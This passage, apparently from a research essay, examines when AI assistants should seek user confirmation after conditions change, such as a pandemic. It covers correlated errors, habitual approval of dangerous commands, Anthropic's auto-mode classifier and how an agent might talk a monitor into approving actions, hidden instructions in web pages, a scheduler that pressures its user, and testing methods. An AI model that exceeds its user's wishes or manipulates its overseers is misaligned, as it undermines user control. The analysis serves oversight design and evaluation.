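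Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. They get a positive result by adding two assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy of a kind that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar situation ("local generalization"). Under these assumptions, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

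*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also do their task well. The algorithm first picks an action, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it goes ahead, though it occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

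The usual objection is that such an agent asks too often, and the mathematics supports it. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the number of questions in *T* decisions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). For 10,000 decisions, ignoring constant factors, the limit is 1,000 questions when *n* is 1, about 6,600 when *n* is 10 and about 9,600 when *n* is 100. Describing a dinner booking in a pandemic could easily take more than ten numbers. The researchers expect that starting with a set of past decisions would reduce the number of questions considerably, but they acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

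The assumption about similarity is the hardest to meet in a pandemic. Friday's booking has the same guests, restaurant, time and price as the one two weeks earlier, which Alice was happy with. If the program compares only these features, the two bookings are almost identical, and the assistant won't ask. The guarantee requires a measure of distance that takes the infection into account, so it holds only if the assistant can already detect the change.

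The guarantee is also only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If Alice approves half of the harmful bookings, an assistant that matches her has met the standard. When no mentor is available, there may be no safe way to learn. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that an agent can't safely explore to find out which actions are beneficial if every situation is far from its past experience. In the first days of an outbreak, an assistant that can't reach Alice shouldn't book a few restaurants to see what happens.

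### When a provider should suspend a class of actions

A provider's assistants can all make the same mistake about the pandemic in the same week, because they share a model, a knowledge cutoff and rules for when to search. Whatever keeps Alice's assistant from noticing the outbreak probably affects the others too. People who book their own dinners hear about the outbreak at different times and react differently, and a person who misjudges it makes only one bad booking.

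Suppose a provider's users make 2,000 bookings a week, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. The average is 20 harmful bookings a week, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors were independent, almost every week would have between 7 and 33. If they all had a single common cause, all 2,000 bookings would be harmful in one week out of 100, and none would be in the other 99. Real errors lie between these extremes, but even a correlation of 0.05 between any two bookings would raise the standard deviation of the weekly total from about 4 to about 45. A provider that has had many good weeks in a row therefore still has little evidence about what a bad week would be like.

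In an epidemic, harms do more than add up, because infected diners infect others and hospitals can run out of beds. If they only added up, correlation would leave the average loss unchanged, and each assistant could go on deciding for itself. Unlike a single assistant, the provider can also have a staff member spend an hour calling the health authority and then apply the answer to every booking in the city. If that hour counts as a loss of 100 and covers 400 bookings, the loss is 0.25 per booking, an eighth of the loss from asking each user.

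A short suspension gives the provider time to make that decision. Suppose it receives 12 bookings an hour from a city, the investigation takes three hours, and *q* is 20% during that time. The table compares the consequences for those 36 bookings, assuming that one in ten held bookings is lost.

| Choice for all 36 bookings | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue booking | 1,440 |
| Ask every user, if they approve half of harmful bookings | 792 |
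| Ask every user, if they answer carefully | 72 |
| Suspend for three hours | 58 |

A provider has the strongest case for suspending an action when the evidence suggests a shared cause, the harm is irreversible or falls on other people, and a short delay would do little harm. A sudden rise in cancellations across a city would justify holding new restaurant bookings for a few hours, and a confirmed closure would justify holding them until the authorities lift it. The provider should also suspend an action when the shared cause is its own mistake, such as an update that stops assistants from checking whether restaurants are open.

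Gipiškis and colleagues note that measures for managing risk can themselves be sources of risk. A suspension is one such measure, because a provider that suspends actions wrongly fails all its users at once, and missed insulin orders would be far worse than missed dinners. The provider should therefore suspend the narrowest class of actions that covers the danger, such as indoor restaurant bookings in one city, and keep handling takeaway, medicine and travel home. It should also tell users what it has stopped and when it will review the decision, so that Alice can still phone the restaurant herself.

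## Asking for confirmation and handling silence

On Monday 9 March, the health authority's advice gives Alice's assistant a reason to ask before it books Friday's table. The shortest question, "Book Thai Noodle for Friday?", would have been fine in any week of the past year. But if Alice hasn't read the news, she will probably say yes, and the assistant will then have her approval for a dinner she may not want.

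A more useful message would be:

> Should I book dinner with Bob at Thai Noodle this Friday, 13 March, at 7 pm? I'm asking because the city's health authority has advised people since Sunday to avoid crowded indoor places. I checked its website at 9 this morning. The restaurant told me today that it will be open. You could also order from there and eat at home with Bob, have a video call, or skip this week. If I don't hear from you by 6 pm on Wednesday, I won't book a table, and I'll let you know.

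The message gives the action, the assumption in doubt, the evidence with its date, and the alternatives. It ends with what will happen if Alice doesn't reply, so she knows what she is choosing if she does nothing. The date lets her tell whether she has heard something newer. The alternatives matter because she might want to see Bob without eating in a crowded room, and a plain "no" would cancel the whole evening.

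The assistant should ask only about what Alice knows better than it does. It can find out whether the restaurant will open, but only she can decide how much risk she accepts. It also shouldn't argue for one answer. The misaligned scheduler consulted Alice too, but kept pressing her to choose the restaurant.

Prompts in current products are closer to the short question. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action, but it doesn't mention a reason for doubt or what happens if the user ignores the card. According to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*, Alexa tells the user about any cancellation fee and cancels only if the user agrees.

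### Approval by habit

A good message doesn't help if Alice approves it without reading it. The best recent measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which in its manual mode asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

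An experiment by the company provides stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the late results. And Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. But the failure rate is so high that more careful users could do much better and still miss most of the dangerous commands. With the illustrative losses from the previous section, asking is never the best choice once a user approves more than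 89% of harmful bookings. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands overall, and about 95% late in a session.

Many users go further and switch the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% had either used a mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet in a 2025 YouGov survey reported by Digital Commerce 360, only 4% were willing to let an AI shopping assistant buy something they hadn't checked first. The two groups differ, but it's quite possible to want to approve an AI's actions and then stop paying attention to its requests.

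Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans may have been poor, so closer attention may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that Alice's assistant should ask once about Friday evening instead of asking separately about the table, the taxi and the courier.

The assistant should also avoid asking for confirmation in ordinary weeks. If Alice has approved 26 identical dinners in a year, she'll be inclined to approve the next one out of habit. When the assistant has a reason to ask, it could give the reason near the top of its message and have her pick from several plans, so that she can't just tap "yes". No one seems to have tested whether this works for a personal assistant.

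### Learning when a question is needed

An assistant can also learn the wrong rule about when to ask questions. In the arithmetic experiment by Shah and colleagues, every example given to Gopher had two unknowns. The model also handled expressions with one or three correctly, so it had clearly learned to match its questions to the number of unknowns. It failed only when there were none, asking needless questions such as "What's 6?" even though the prompt told it to give the answer once all the values were known. Its behavior fit the goal "ask at least one question, then answer."

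A developer could also make an assistant ask too many questions by training it only on bookings that needed one. Alice would then have to confirm details she had already made clear, such as the day of the dinner. Training the assistant only on ordinary weeks, when it was right to book without asking, is more dangerous in a pandemic because the assistant may learn that dinners never need a question. The training set should therefore include pairs of cases that look alike but call for different behavior, such as the same booking with and without new health advice.

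Training on worked examples can improve the choice, as it did in the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. Anthropic instead moved much of the decision to a separate model. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews the riskier actions in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones.
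2. A slower check reasons about the flagged actions only. It brought the share of harmless actions blocked down to 0.4%.

After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user. The second stage prevents a lot of interruptions, but it also lets more unwanted actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Auto mode still did far better than the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

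This design would help with one part of the scheduler problem. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations before the classifier reads the record, so that Claude can't talk the classifier into approving an action. An assistant determined to book Thai Noodle likewise couldn't persuade the classifier with arguments about the curry.

But the classifier doesn't receive search results either, because web pages may contain hostile instructions. In Alice's case, it would receive a standing instruction to book dinner and a request to book dinner, but not the health advice, so it would probably allow the booking. A provider could fix this by looking up the city's rules itself and passing them to the classifier as trusted facts. Anthropic has done something similar for code. The classifier now receives the current state of the user's files before a command that could discard unsaved work is run.

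### Timing, and how long a "yes" lasts

The assistant has to ask Alice while her answer can still change what it does. Suppose Thai Noodle usually fills up by Wednesday night and Alice sometimes takes a day to reply. The assistant has to ask by Tuesday evening, and asking on Monday leaves time for a reminder. If it has already reserved a table, it should count back from the deadline for cancelling without a fee, and allow for the hours when nobody at the restaurant answers the phone.

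Approvals go out of date too, so asking very early doesn't solve the problem. If Alice had approved Friday's dinner in mid-February, she would have been approving an ordinary evening out. The program should save each approval with the facts Alice saw when she gave it, and repeat the lookups just before it acts.

The assistant shouldn't ask again about every change. A reasonable test is whether the new fact would have belonged in the original message. If the restaurant moves the table from 7:00 to 7:15, the assistant can tell Alice without asking. If the health authority now advises against all indoor gatherings, it should ask again and point out what has changed since Monday. If the city closes the restaurants, the assistant can no longer do anything she approved.

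Approval for one thing can also look like approval for another. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that didn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Similarly, if a user says "yes, book it" on Monday to a table for two at the usual price, that doesn't permit the assistant to book a non-refundable banquet when the ordinary tables are gone.

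With a standing instruction, an assistant can act months after the user agreed to it. For example, Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item when the price falls to a level the user has chosen, a feature Amazon calls auto-buy. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reports that the user ticks a box once and has 24 hours after a purchase to cancel it. According to a user-written page on Slickdeals, a bargain-hunting forum, requests last six months by default.

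Suppose someone planning a spring holiday asks the assistant in January to buy a suitcase once the price falls to $80. In March a pandemic stops most travel, demand for luggage collapses and the price drops to $80. The pandemic has triggered the purchase of a suitcase it also made useless. The 24 hours help only if the buyer notices the order in a week when they have a lot else to read.

A time limit alone would not have prevented this, since the request was only two months old. Alice's standing instruction should count as consent only while the conditions behind it hold, as far as the assistant can tell. It should also have a review date, because the assistant can't know all of those conditions. Asking her twice a year whether she still wants the arrangement seems enough for a cheap, easily cancelled dinner. The interval should be shorter for large payments or anything that sends a person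 somewhere.

Between reviews, each dinner Alice attends is also evidence that the arrangement still suits her, and two cancellations in a row suggest that it doesn't. After a long break, such as the eleven weeks during the lockdown when she didn't use the assistant, the assistant should ask her before it starts booking again, even if the review date is months away.

### When Alice doesn't reply

If Alice doesn't reply, she may be happy with the usual plan, or she may be busy, ill, without a phone signal or leaving a flooded town. In an emergency, the last three are much more likely, and the assistant has the least reason to treat silence as a "yes".

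The assistant should instead decide what to do based on whether it can undo the action and what will happen at the deadline. The rules in the table are judgments rather than findings.

| Situation | What to do without a reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | Wait, and remind her once | Choosing a restaurant for next month |
| Acting could hurt someone or is hard to undo | Let the deadline pass and tell her | Friday's table while the health advice stands |
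| Waiting would lose an option that a free, reversible step can keep | Take the step, and set a time to undo it | A refundable hotel room outside an evacuation zone |
| An existing order has become useless | Cancel it if it is easy to replace, and tell her | The taxi to the closed restaurant |
| Stopping would cause serious harm | Continue as usual, and try other ways to reach her | The monthly insulin order |

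Some products use the same default for every task. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a scheduled task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it, and inactive tasks may pause automatically. Pausing is the right default for a task that arranges a dinner during an outbreak, but not for one that manages insulin. A user who relies on a scheduled task for medicine needs to know that it may stop when she is too ill to look at her phone.

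Gemini Spark is an agent that carries out scheduled tasks. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Google advises people not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive.

The assistant also needs to check in advance whether it can undo an action. Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* tells users that Alexa can't cancel or change a booked appointment, so they have to contact the business themselves. If Alice had booked a plumber this way and then had to evacuate, her assistant couldn't cancel the appointment through the same service. Before booking, the assistant should record that it won't be able to cancel, and save the plumber's phone number.

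If Alice is in hospital and hasn't replied for three days, someone else may need to decide about her bills and deliveries. The assistant shouldn't choose that person itself, or tell Bob that Alice isn't answering her messages, since that could reveal something she wants to keep private. Instead, Alice can name a contact when she sets up the assistant and list what that person may decide.

When Alice is offline, the assistant should start counting the waiting time only when the question reaches her phone. Her silence shouldn't count as an answer to a question that was never delivered. If the app can't reach her, the assistant can try a text message. Once she is back online, it should withdraw the expired questions and send one summary, because she would be tempted to approve a dozen old prompts all at once.

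During an evacuation, even a well-written question can do harm if Alice reads it while driving. The assistant should hold back messages that don't affect her safety or her journey, and handle what it can of the rest without her. Hotel rooms near a disaster may be gone within the hour, so if she has authorized this kind of spending, the assistant can reserve a refundable room along her route and send her a short message with the address. It can also pause the groceries due at her house and ask about a new delivery date later.

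### When everyone needs an answer at once

A system that asks for confirmation only occasionally can still fail if an emergency makes every copy ask on the same day. The clearest recorded case comes from driving, so it is only an analogy for a personal assistant.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests came in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

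*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes social media videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

Waymo says that requests for confirmation delayed its cars, but it doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. The failed traffic lights would have caused gridlock anyway. The company says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. But success with a few cars at a few intersections had not shown what would happen when a large fleet needed help at the same time.

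The failure can be so sudden because the backlog grows every hour that requests exceed what staff can answer. Suppose a provider's staff can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receive 40. If an outbreak raises the number received to 300, the backlog grows by 240 an hour. After three hours, 720 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 12 hours to reach the front. Doubling the staff at the start would cut that wait to four and a half hours, which is still too late for a dinner the same evening.

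Alice answers her own assistant's questions, so she doesn't have to wait in the provider's queue. But if thousands of assistants phone the same restaurants on Monday to ask whether they will open, most calls will go unanswered. The provider should have one assistant call each restaurant and share the answer with the rest.

Waymo's main remedy is similar. It began sending information about regional outages to the whole fleet, so a car approaching a dark signal already has the explanation and has less need to ask for confirmation. An assistant provider could likewise send the health advice and the closure order to all its assistants once, with the source and date. Each assistant would then ask its user only about what the user wants.

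Alice can also get more questions than she has time to answer. The closure on Thursday affects her table, taxi, courier and standing instruction, so her assistant should send one message telling her what it has cancelled or paused and asking where Bob's present should go. Asking one broader question, such as whether she wants to avoid crowded indoor places for now, could also settle many later bookings. The assistant should save her answer with an end date so that it doesn't become another out-of-date assumption.

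According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car could require moving another first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Waiting for an answer can also do harm when the system stops in a bad place, as these cars did. A personal assistant would make a similar mistake if it cancelled Alice's flight home before asking which replacement she preferred. It should ask before it starts steps that it can't safely leave half done.

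### The rules that companies publish

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple have all published rules for when their assistants ask users for confirmation. The rules depend mostly on the kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers web tasks in ChatGPT Work, the company's current agent for longer jobs. The agent requires confirmation before actions, such as bookings, that could be hard to reverse or create a real-world commitment. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists scheduling events among the actions that need confirmation, and Gemini may leave the final step of a payment to the user.

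Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how users can approve each action themselves, leave approval to an automatic check, or skip approvals. The automatic check is the default in the newer version of the side panel. Amazon requires Alexa+ to confirm the details before it books a local service. For restaurant bookings, Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+* describes follow-up questions about food, time and place.

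*Secure your app*, a talk for developers at Apple's 2026 conference, explains when Siri asks for confirmation. When Siri chooses an action in an app, the system combines a fixed rating of the action's risk with what Apple calls the "dynamic system state". If the combined risk is high, the user has to confirm the action, and refusing blocks it.

| Company and product | Asks before | Closest provision for changed conditions |
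|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Work | Bookings, payments and other commitments or hard-to-reverse actions | Monitoring tasks that the user sets up |
| Google, Gemini Spark | Messages, purchases, web forms and changes to the user's data | Schedules that an event can trigger, such as a flight delay |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Each action in manual mode; sensitive data and new authorizations in every mode; it bars purchases | None listed |
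| Amazon, Alexa+ local services | Bookings, and cancellations with a fee | None listed; for restaurants, it suggests others if the first choice is unavailable |
| Apple, Siri | Actions with a high combined risk | A risk rating that varies with the state of the system |

None of these rules makes a change in the outside world a reason to ask for confirmation. Google's flight-delay trigger comes close, but the user has to anticipate the event, and few people in 2019 would have written a rule for a pandemic. Apple's system state is narrower than the term suggests. The talk is about attackers who hide instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as a timer whose label could carry them, and doesn't cover events like a city-wide closure of restaurants.

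Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant would ask Alice to confirm the restaurant booking on the Monday of the outbreak, because a booking is a commitment. But it would have asked the same question before every other dinner that year, and the rule doesn't require it to mention the health advice. Anthropic's automatic mode would probably interrupt her less in ordinary weeks, but it looks for unsafe actions such as leaks of private data, so it probably wouldn't ask about a dinner reservation during the outbreak either. Both assistants may do better than their published rules require, since an assistant that has read the news can mention the outbreak unprompted.

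Apple's structure would be the easiest to extend, because it already adjusts a fixed risk rating to the current situation. A developer could make that adjustment take recent lookups into account, so that health advice against crowded rooms raises the risk rating for restaurant bookings in the city but not for takeaway orders. The same change should make the assistant ask again about actions the user has already approved. OpenAI sets a precedent with ChatGPT's "Always allow" setting, specifying that a saved approval doesn't override its safety protections. If Alice had chosen "Always allow" for her restaurant app in January, the assistant should still send her the full question in March.

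## Testing an assistant under changed conditions

A developer can find out before an outbreak whether an assistant will send Alice the full question. The basic test is to give the assistant the same request twice, once in ordinary conditions and once in simulated changed ones, and compare what it does.

### Writing paired scenarios

The tester starts with one action, such as Friday's booking, and lists the fixed features it relies on. For each feature, the tester writes a changed version and decides in advance which response would be acceptable.

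| Fixed feature | Changed version | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants may open | The city closes indoor dining | Don't book, and tell Alice |
| A crowded room is safe | The health authority advises against crowded rooms | Ask before booking |
| Guests can get home at night | A curfew starts at 9 pm | Offer an earlier table |
| Tap water is safe | Officials tell the district to boil its water | Check with the restaurant, then ask |
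| Alice can answer messages | The mobile network fails | Hold the booking and keep trying to reach her |

Each row becomes a pair of scenarios with the same request, memories and calendar. The normal version should also contain some irrelevant news, such as a bus strike in another city. Otherwise an assistant could pass by asking the user whenever a search turns up anything alarming.

The tester should also vary how the assistant can learn about the change:

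- Alice mentions the closure in her message.
- The closure order is on the city's website, but nobody mentions it.
- Bob writes that his office has sent everyone home until further notice.
- The city hasn't published the order yet, or the search tool is down.

Comparing these versions helps locate the fault. If the assistant holds off on booking when Alice mentions the closure but not when the closure order appears only on the website, it needs a rule that forces a lookup. If it books even after she mentions the closure, more searching won't help. The tester can then have a simulated Alice refuse the restaurant and explain why, to see whether the assistant arranges a video call or argues for the curry, as the misaligned scheduler does.

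If the assistant looked in the right places and the news wasn't available anywhere, a booking shouldn't count as a failure. It should count as one if the assistant skipped the check, or told Alice that restaurants were open when its search had failed.

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn existing test tasks into changing ones, such as a flight booking interrupted by a typhoon warning. The system can announce a change, reveal part of it, or leave the agent to discover it with its tools. It produced 2,095 scenarios in 36 simulated environments.

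A model can do much worse when no error message signals a problem. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools break during a task. The model completed 67% of tasks when a temporary fault came with an error message, but only 17% when the tool briefly returned wrong output without one. Alice's booking is more like the second case, because the booking tool works normally and gives no error message.

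The test should cover the whole product, including the program that runs the model. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the same smart-home tasks in different programs. It scored 94% with Claude Code and 45% with Factory Droid. Each combination had only 10 to 30 cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's score in one product is a poor guide to its score in another.

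### Scoring what the assistant does

An assistant can write a sensible message about the outbreak and still book the table, so the test has to score actions as well as words. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated smartphone with apps for tasks such as email, shopping and booking taxis. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of correct actions. The agent can read any amount without penalty.

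This checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model judging alone agreed on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct. For Alice, ordinary code can check whether a reservation exists, whether money has moved and what is in her calendar. A person or a model still has to judge whether the message to her gives the reason, the date of the evidence and the alternatives.

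The record of lookups matters too, because an assistant could end up with the right booking by luck. The smart-home benchmark *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires certain lookups for a task to count as a success. An agent has to find out which devices are in a room before it controls one.

The tester also has to check that the scoring works. Yang and colleagues try two solutions on each changed scenario, and the checker must reject the one that suited the original task and accept the one that adapts to the change. With the change switched off, the checker must give the same results as the original checker. For Alice, an ordinary booking should pass in the normal version and fail after the closure.

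The scoring should also penalize an assistant that changes more than it needs to. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have authority to reschedule a meeting just because the room becomes unavailable. Similarly, Alice's assistant can't assume it may invite Bob to her home because the restaurant is closed.

### Calculating a balanced score

Suppose an assistant correctly asks or holds off in 70 of 100 changed cases and asks needlessly in 20 of 100 normal ones. It is right in 70% of the changed cases and 80% of the normal ones, so its balanced score is the average of the two, 75%. As with TicToc's average, an assistant that always asks, always books or asks at random scores 50%.

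If the cases are independent, the margin of error with 100 of each kind is about six points either way, so another assistant that scores 78% may be no better.

The tester can also count the pairs in which the assistant got both versions right. If it got one version right 70% of the time and the other 80%, that share could be from 50% to 70%. An assistant that asks at random half the time would get both right in about 25% of pairs, so this count makes guessing easier to spot.

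A balanced score weights the two conditions equally, but changed conditions are rare in most years and common in an outbreak. The table uses the earlier illustrative losses of 200 for a harmful dinner and 2 for a question. It assumes that every booking in changed conditions is harmful, that the assistant asks instead of holding, and that users answer carefully.

| Assistant | Asks in changed cases | Asks in normal cases | Balanced score | Loss per 1,000 bookings, 1% changed | Loss per 1,000 bookings, 10% changed |
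|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 75% | 1,010 | 6,500 |
| B | 90% | 45% | 72.5% | 1,109 | 2,990 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always books | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

A has the higher balanced score and does slightly better than B when 1% of bookings occur under changed conditions. When 10% do, B's loss is less than half of A's, and always asking does better than either, at least until users start approving everything by habit. A developer should therefore report both rates along with the average, and could make the assistant ask more readily once an outbreak begins.

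### What 300 trials without harm can prove

Suppose the assistant takes no harmful action in 300 independent trials under changed conditions. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

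A bound of 1% still allows 20 harmful bookings among the 2,000 that a provider's users might make in the first week of an outbreak.

Independent trials are also hard to get. Three hundred rewordings of "the city has closed its restaurants" mostly test the same thing. If the tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the assistant does the same thing in all ten runs of each scenario, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Repeated runs are still worthwhile because a model's answers can vary, but new scenarios add more evidence.

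The bound also applies only to the kinds of event in the test. An assistant that passes every test on closures and health advice could still fail often in a flood.

### Varying the fixed features

Shah and colleagues proposed a broader measurement, which is to estimate what fraction of fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when someone varies them. Shah and colleagues also give a toy example that shows why varying a feature can expose a wrong goal. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by giving each flight a score:

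score = *a* × cost + *b* × stops + *c* × (1 for a night flight, 0 otherwise)

Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2. Both sets fit her past choices, because she always picked a nonstop flight over flights with a stop, and both penalize stops heavily. Now suppose both available flights are nonstop, one costing 4 by day and the other 8 at night. Alice's true weights give them scores of −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights give them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the more expensive night flight.

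A tester could make the measurement on a real assistant by varying one feature at a time. Suppose the tester varies 40 features, and the assistant makes a wrong booking in 10 cases. In eight of them, it corrects the plan once the simulated Alice points out the change, so it had probably missed the news or failed to use it. In the other two, it keeps pressing for the restaurant, although it can arrange a video call when asked to in a different prompt. Only these two cases count, so the estimate would be 2 in 40, or 5%.

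That percentage depends on how the tester draws up the list. Splitting "there is no pandemic" into ten features, such as open restaurants and open gyms, could change the result even if the assistant stayed the same. The measurement is therefore better for comparing two assistants on the same list than for estimating how common the fault is in general.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this measurement for simple game-playing agents. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, then tested each agent in 276 unfamiliar environments, each with a different pair of objects. The agents behaved fairly predictably. In a subset of 108, simple scores for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the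 agents more than color.

Some agents trained on one target and then on another, and they often still preferred features of the first target afterward. If assistants behave similarly, a developer who trains on ordinary bookings and adds a few outbreak scenarios at the end may not fully remove a preference for restaurants. But Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze, and they don't estimate what fraction of fixed features cause problems.

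The earlier demonstrations can't fill that gap. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that some of them used very crude differences between training and test, so they show that goal misgeneralization can occur but are not evidence that it occurs in realistic settings. It adds that in the real world, a system with a wrong goal may often fail instead of pursuing that goal competently.

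### How much variety fixes the problem

When the relevant feature is known, varying it in training can work well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a CoinRun agent that ran to the end of a level and ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had reached the coin only by accident. They then trained an agent with the coin at random places in the last 20% of the level. It learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

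A tester can adapt the invisible coin test by changing a relevant fact and checking whether the assistant's plans change. If Bob has moved abroad and the assistant still books a table for two, it probably isn't taking Bob into account at all.

The variety needed differs by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds and varied the share of cases that distinguished the true goal from a proxy. With standard training, such cases had to make up about 1% of the total in one environment and about 10% in two others. Earlier work found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. These figures don't carry over to an assistant, but they fit the earlier proof that a few such cases may not be enough.

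The main objection is that nobody can list every relevant feature. Shah and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that developers miss important features even in image classification. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A list for a personal assistant would have to cover public health, transport, money, law and much else.

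One response is to have a program search for the difficult cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that favor situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In most of their tests, these methods found the rare cases that distinguished the right goal from a wrong one and used them more often, so the agent needed fewer of them to learn the right goal. But a search can find only cases that its generator can produce. When no training case distinguished the goals, the search worked only if it could edit ordinary cases into ones that did.

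A language model can suggest events the developer hasn't thought of, but it also inherits assumptions about what is likely from its training data. The system built by Yang and colleagues discards events it judges implausible. In 2019, a filter like that might well have discarded the closure of restaurants across most of the world. When testing an assistant on unprecedented events, a tester should keep unlikely events unless they are impossible or irrelevant.

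Another safeguard is to exclude whole kinds of event from training and use them only for testing. A developer could train the assistant on outbreaks, strikes and storms, then test it on power cuts and contaminated water as well. If it scores 90% on the kinds it trained on and 65% on the others, the 65% is the better estimate of how it would handle an unprecedented event. Even that may be too high, because the test includes only events that someone thought of in advance.

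### What current benchmarks cover

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios, and those that test adaptability are the closest to Alice's case. In one, the user is meeting a friend to view a property and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. When Froger and colleagues published the benchmark in February 2026, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best adaptability score, 42%. GPT-5.5 later reached 55%, according to Yang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 averages 56% over the five main categories, compared with 48% for GPT-5. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

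Tasks in another category require the agent to act on time, for example by ordering a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 completed none of these tasks at its highest reasoning setting, because the simulated clock kept running while it was thinking. When thinking took no simulated time, it completed 34%. An assistant helping with an evacuation could therefore act too late because it spent too long thinking.

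Half of SimuHome's 600 smart-home tasks are impossible as stated, to test whether an agent notices when it can't do what the user wants. Scheduled commands are the hardest part. The simulator confirms that it has saved a command but sends no error if the command later fails, much as Alice's booking goes through without a warning. GPT-5.1 completed 56 to 72% of the feasible scheduling tasks, depending on the type.

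Asking the agent to review its own schedule barely helped. In two types of scheduling task, GPT-4.1 recovered from at most 18.5% of its errors after such a review. When the system told it immediately that a command had failed, it recovered from 55–67% of errors. Real homes can't always provide such a signal, but Seo and colleagues suggest that an agent could first try its plan in a fast simulation. Newer models score much higher on the version of SimuHome that Dai and colleagues adapted, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 99% in its best setup, but the versions differ too much for a direct comparison.

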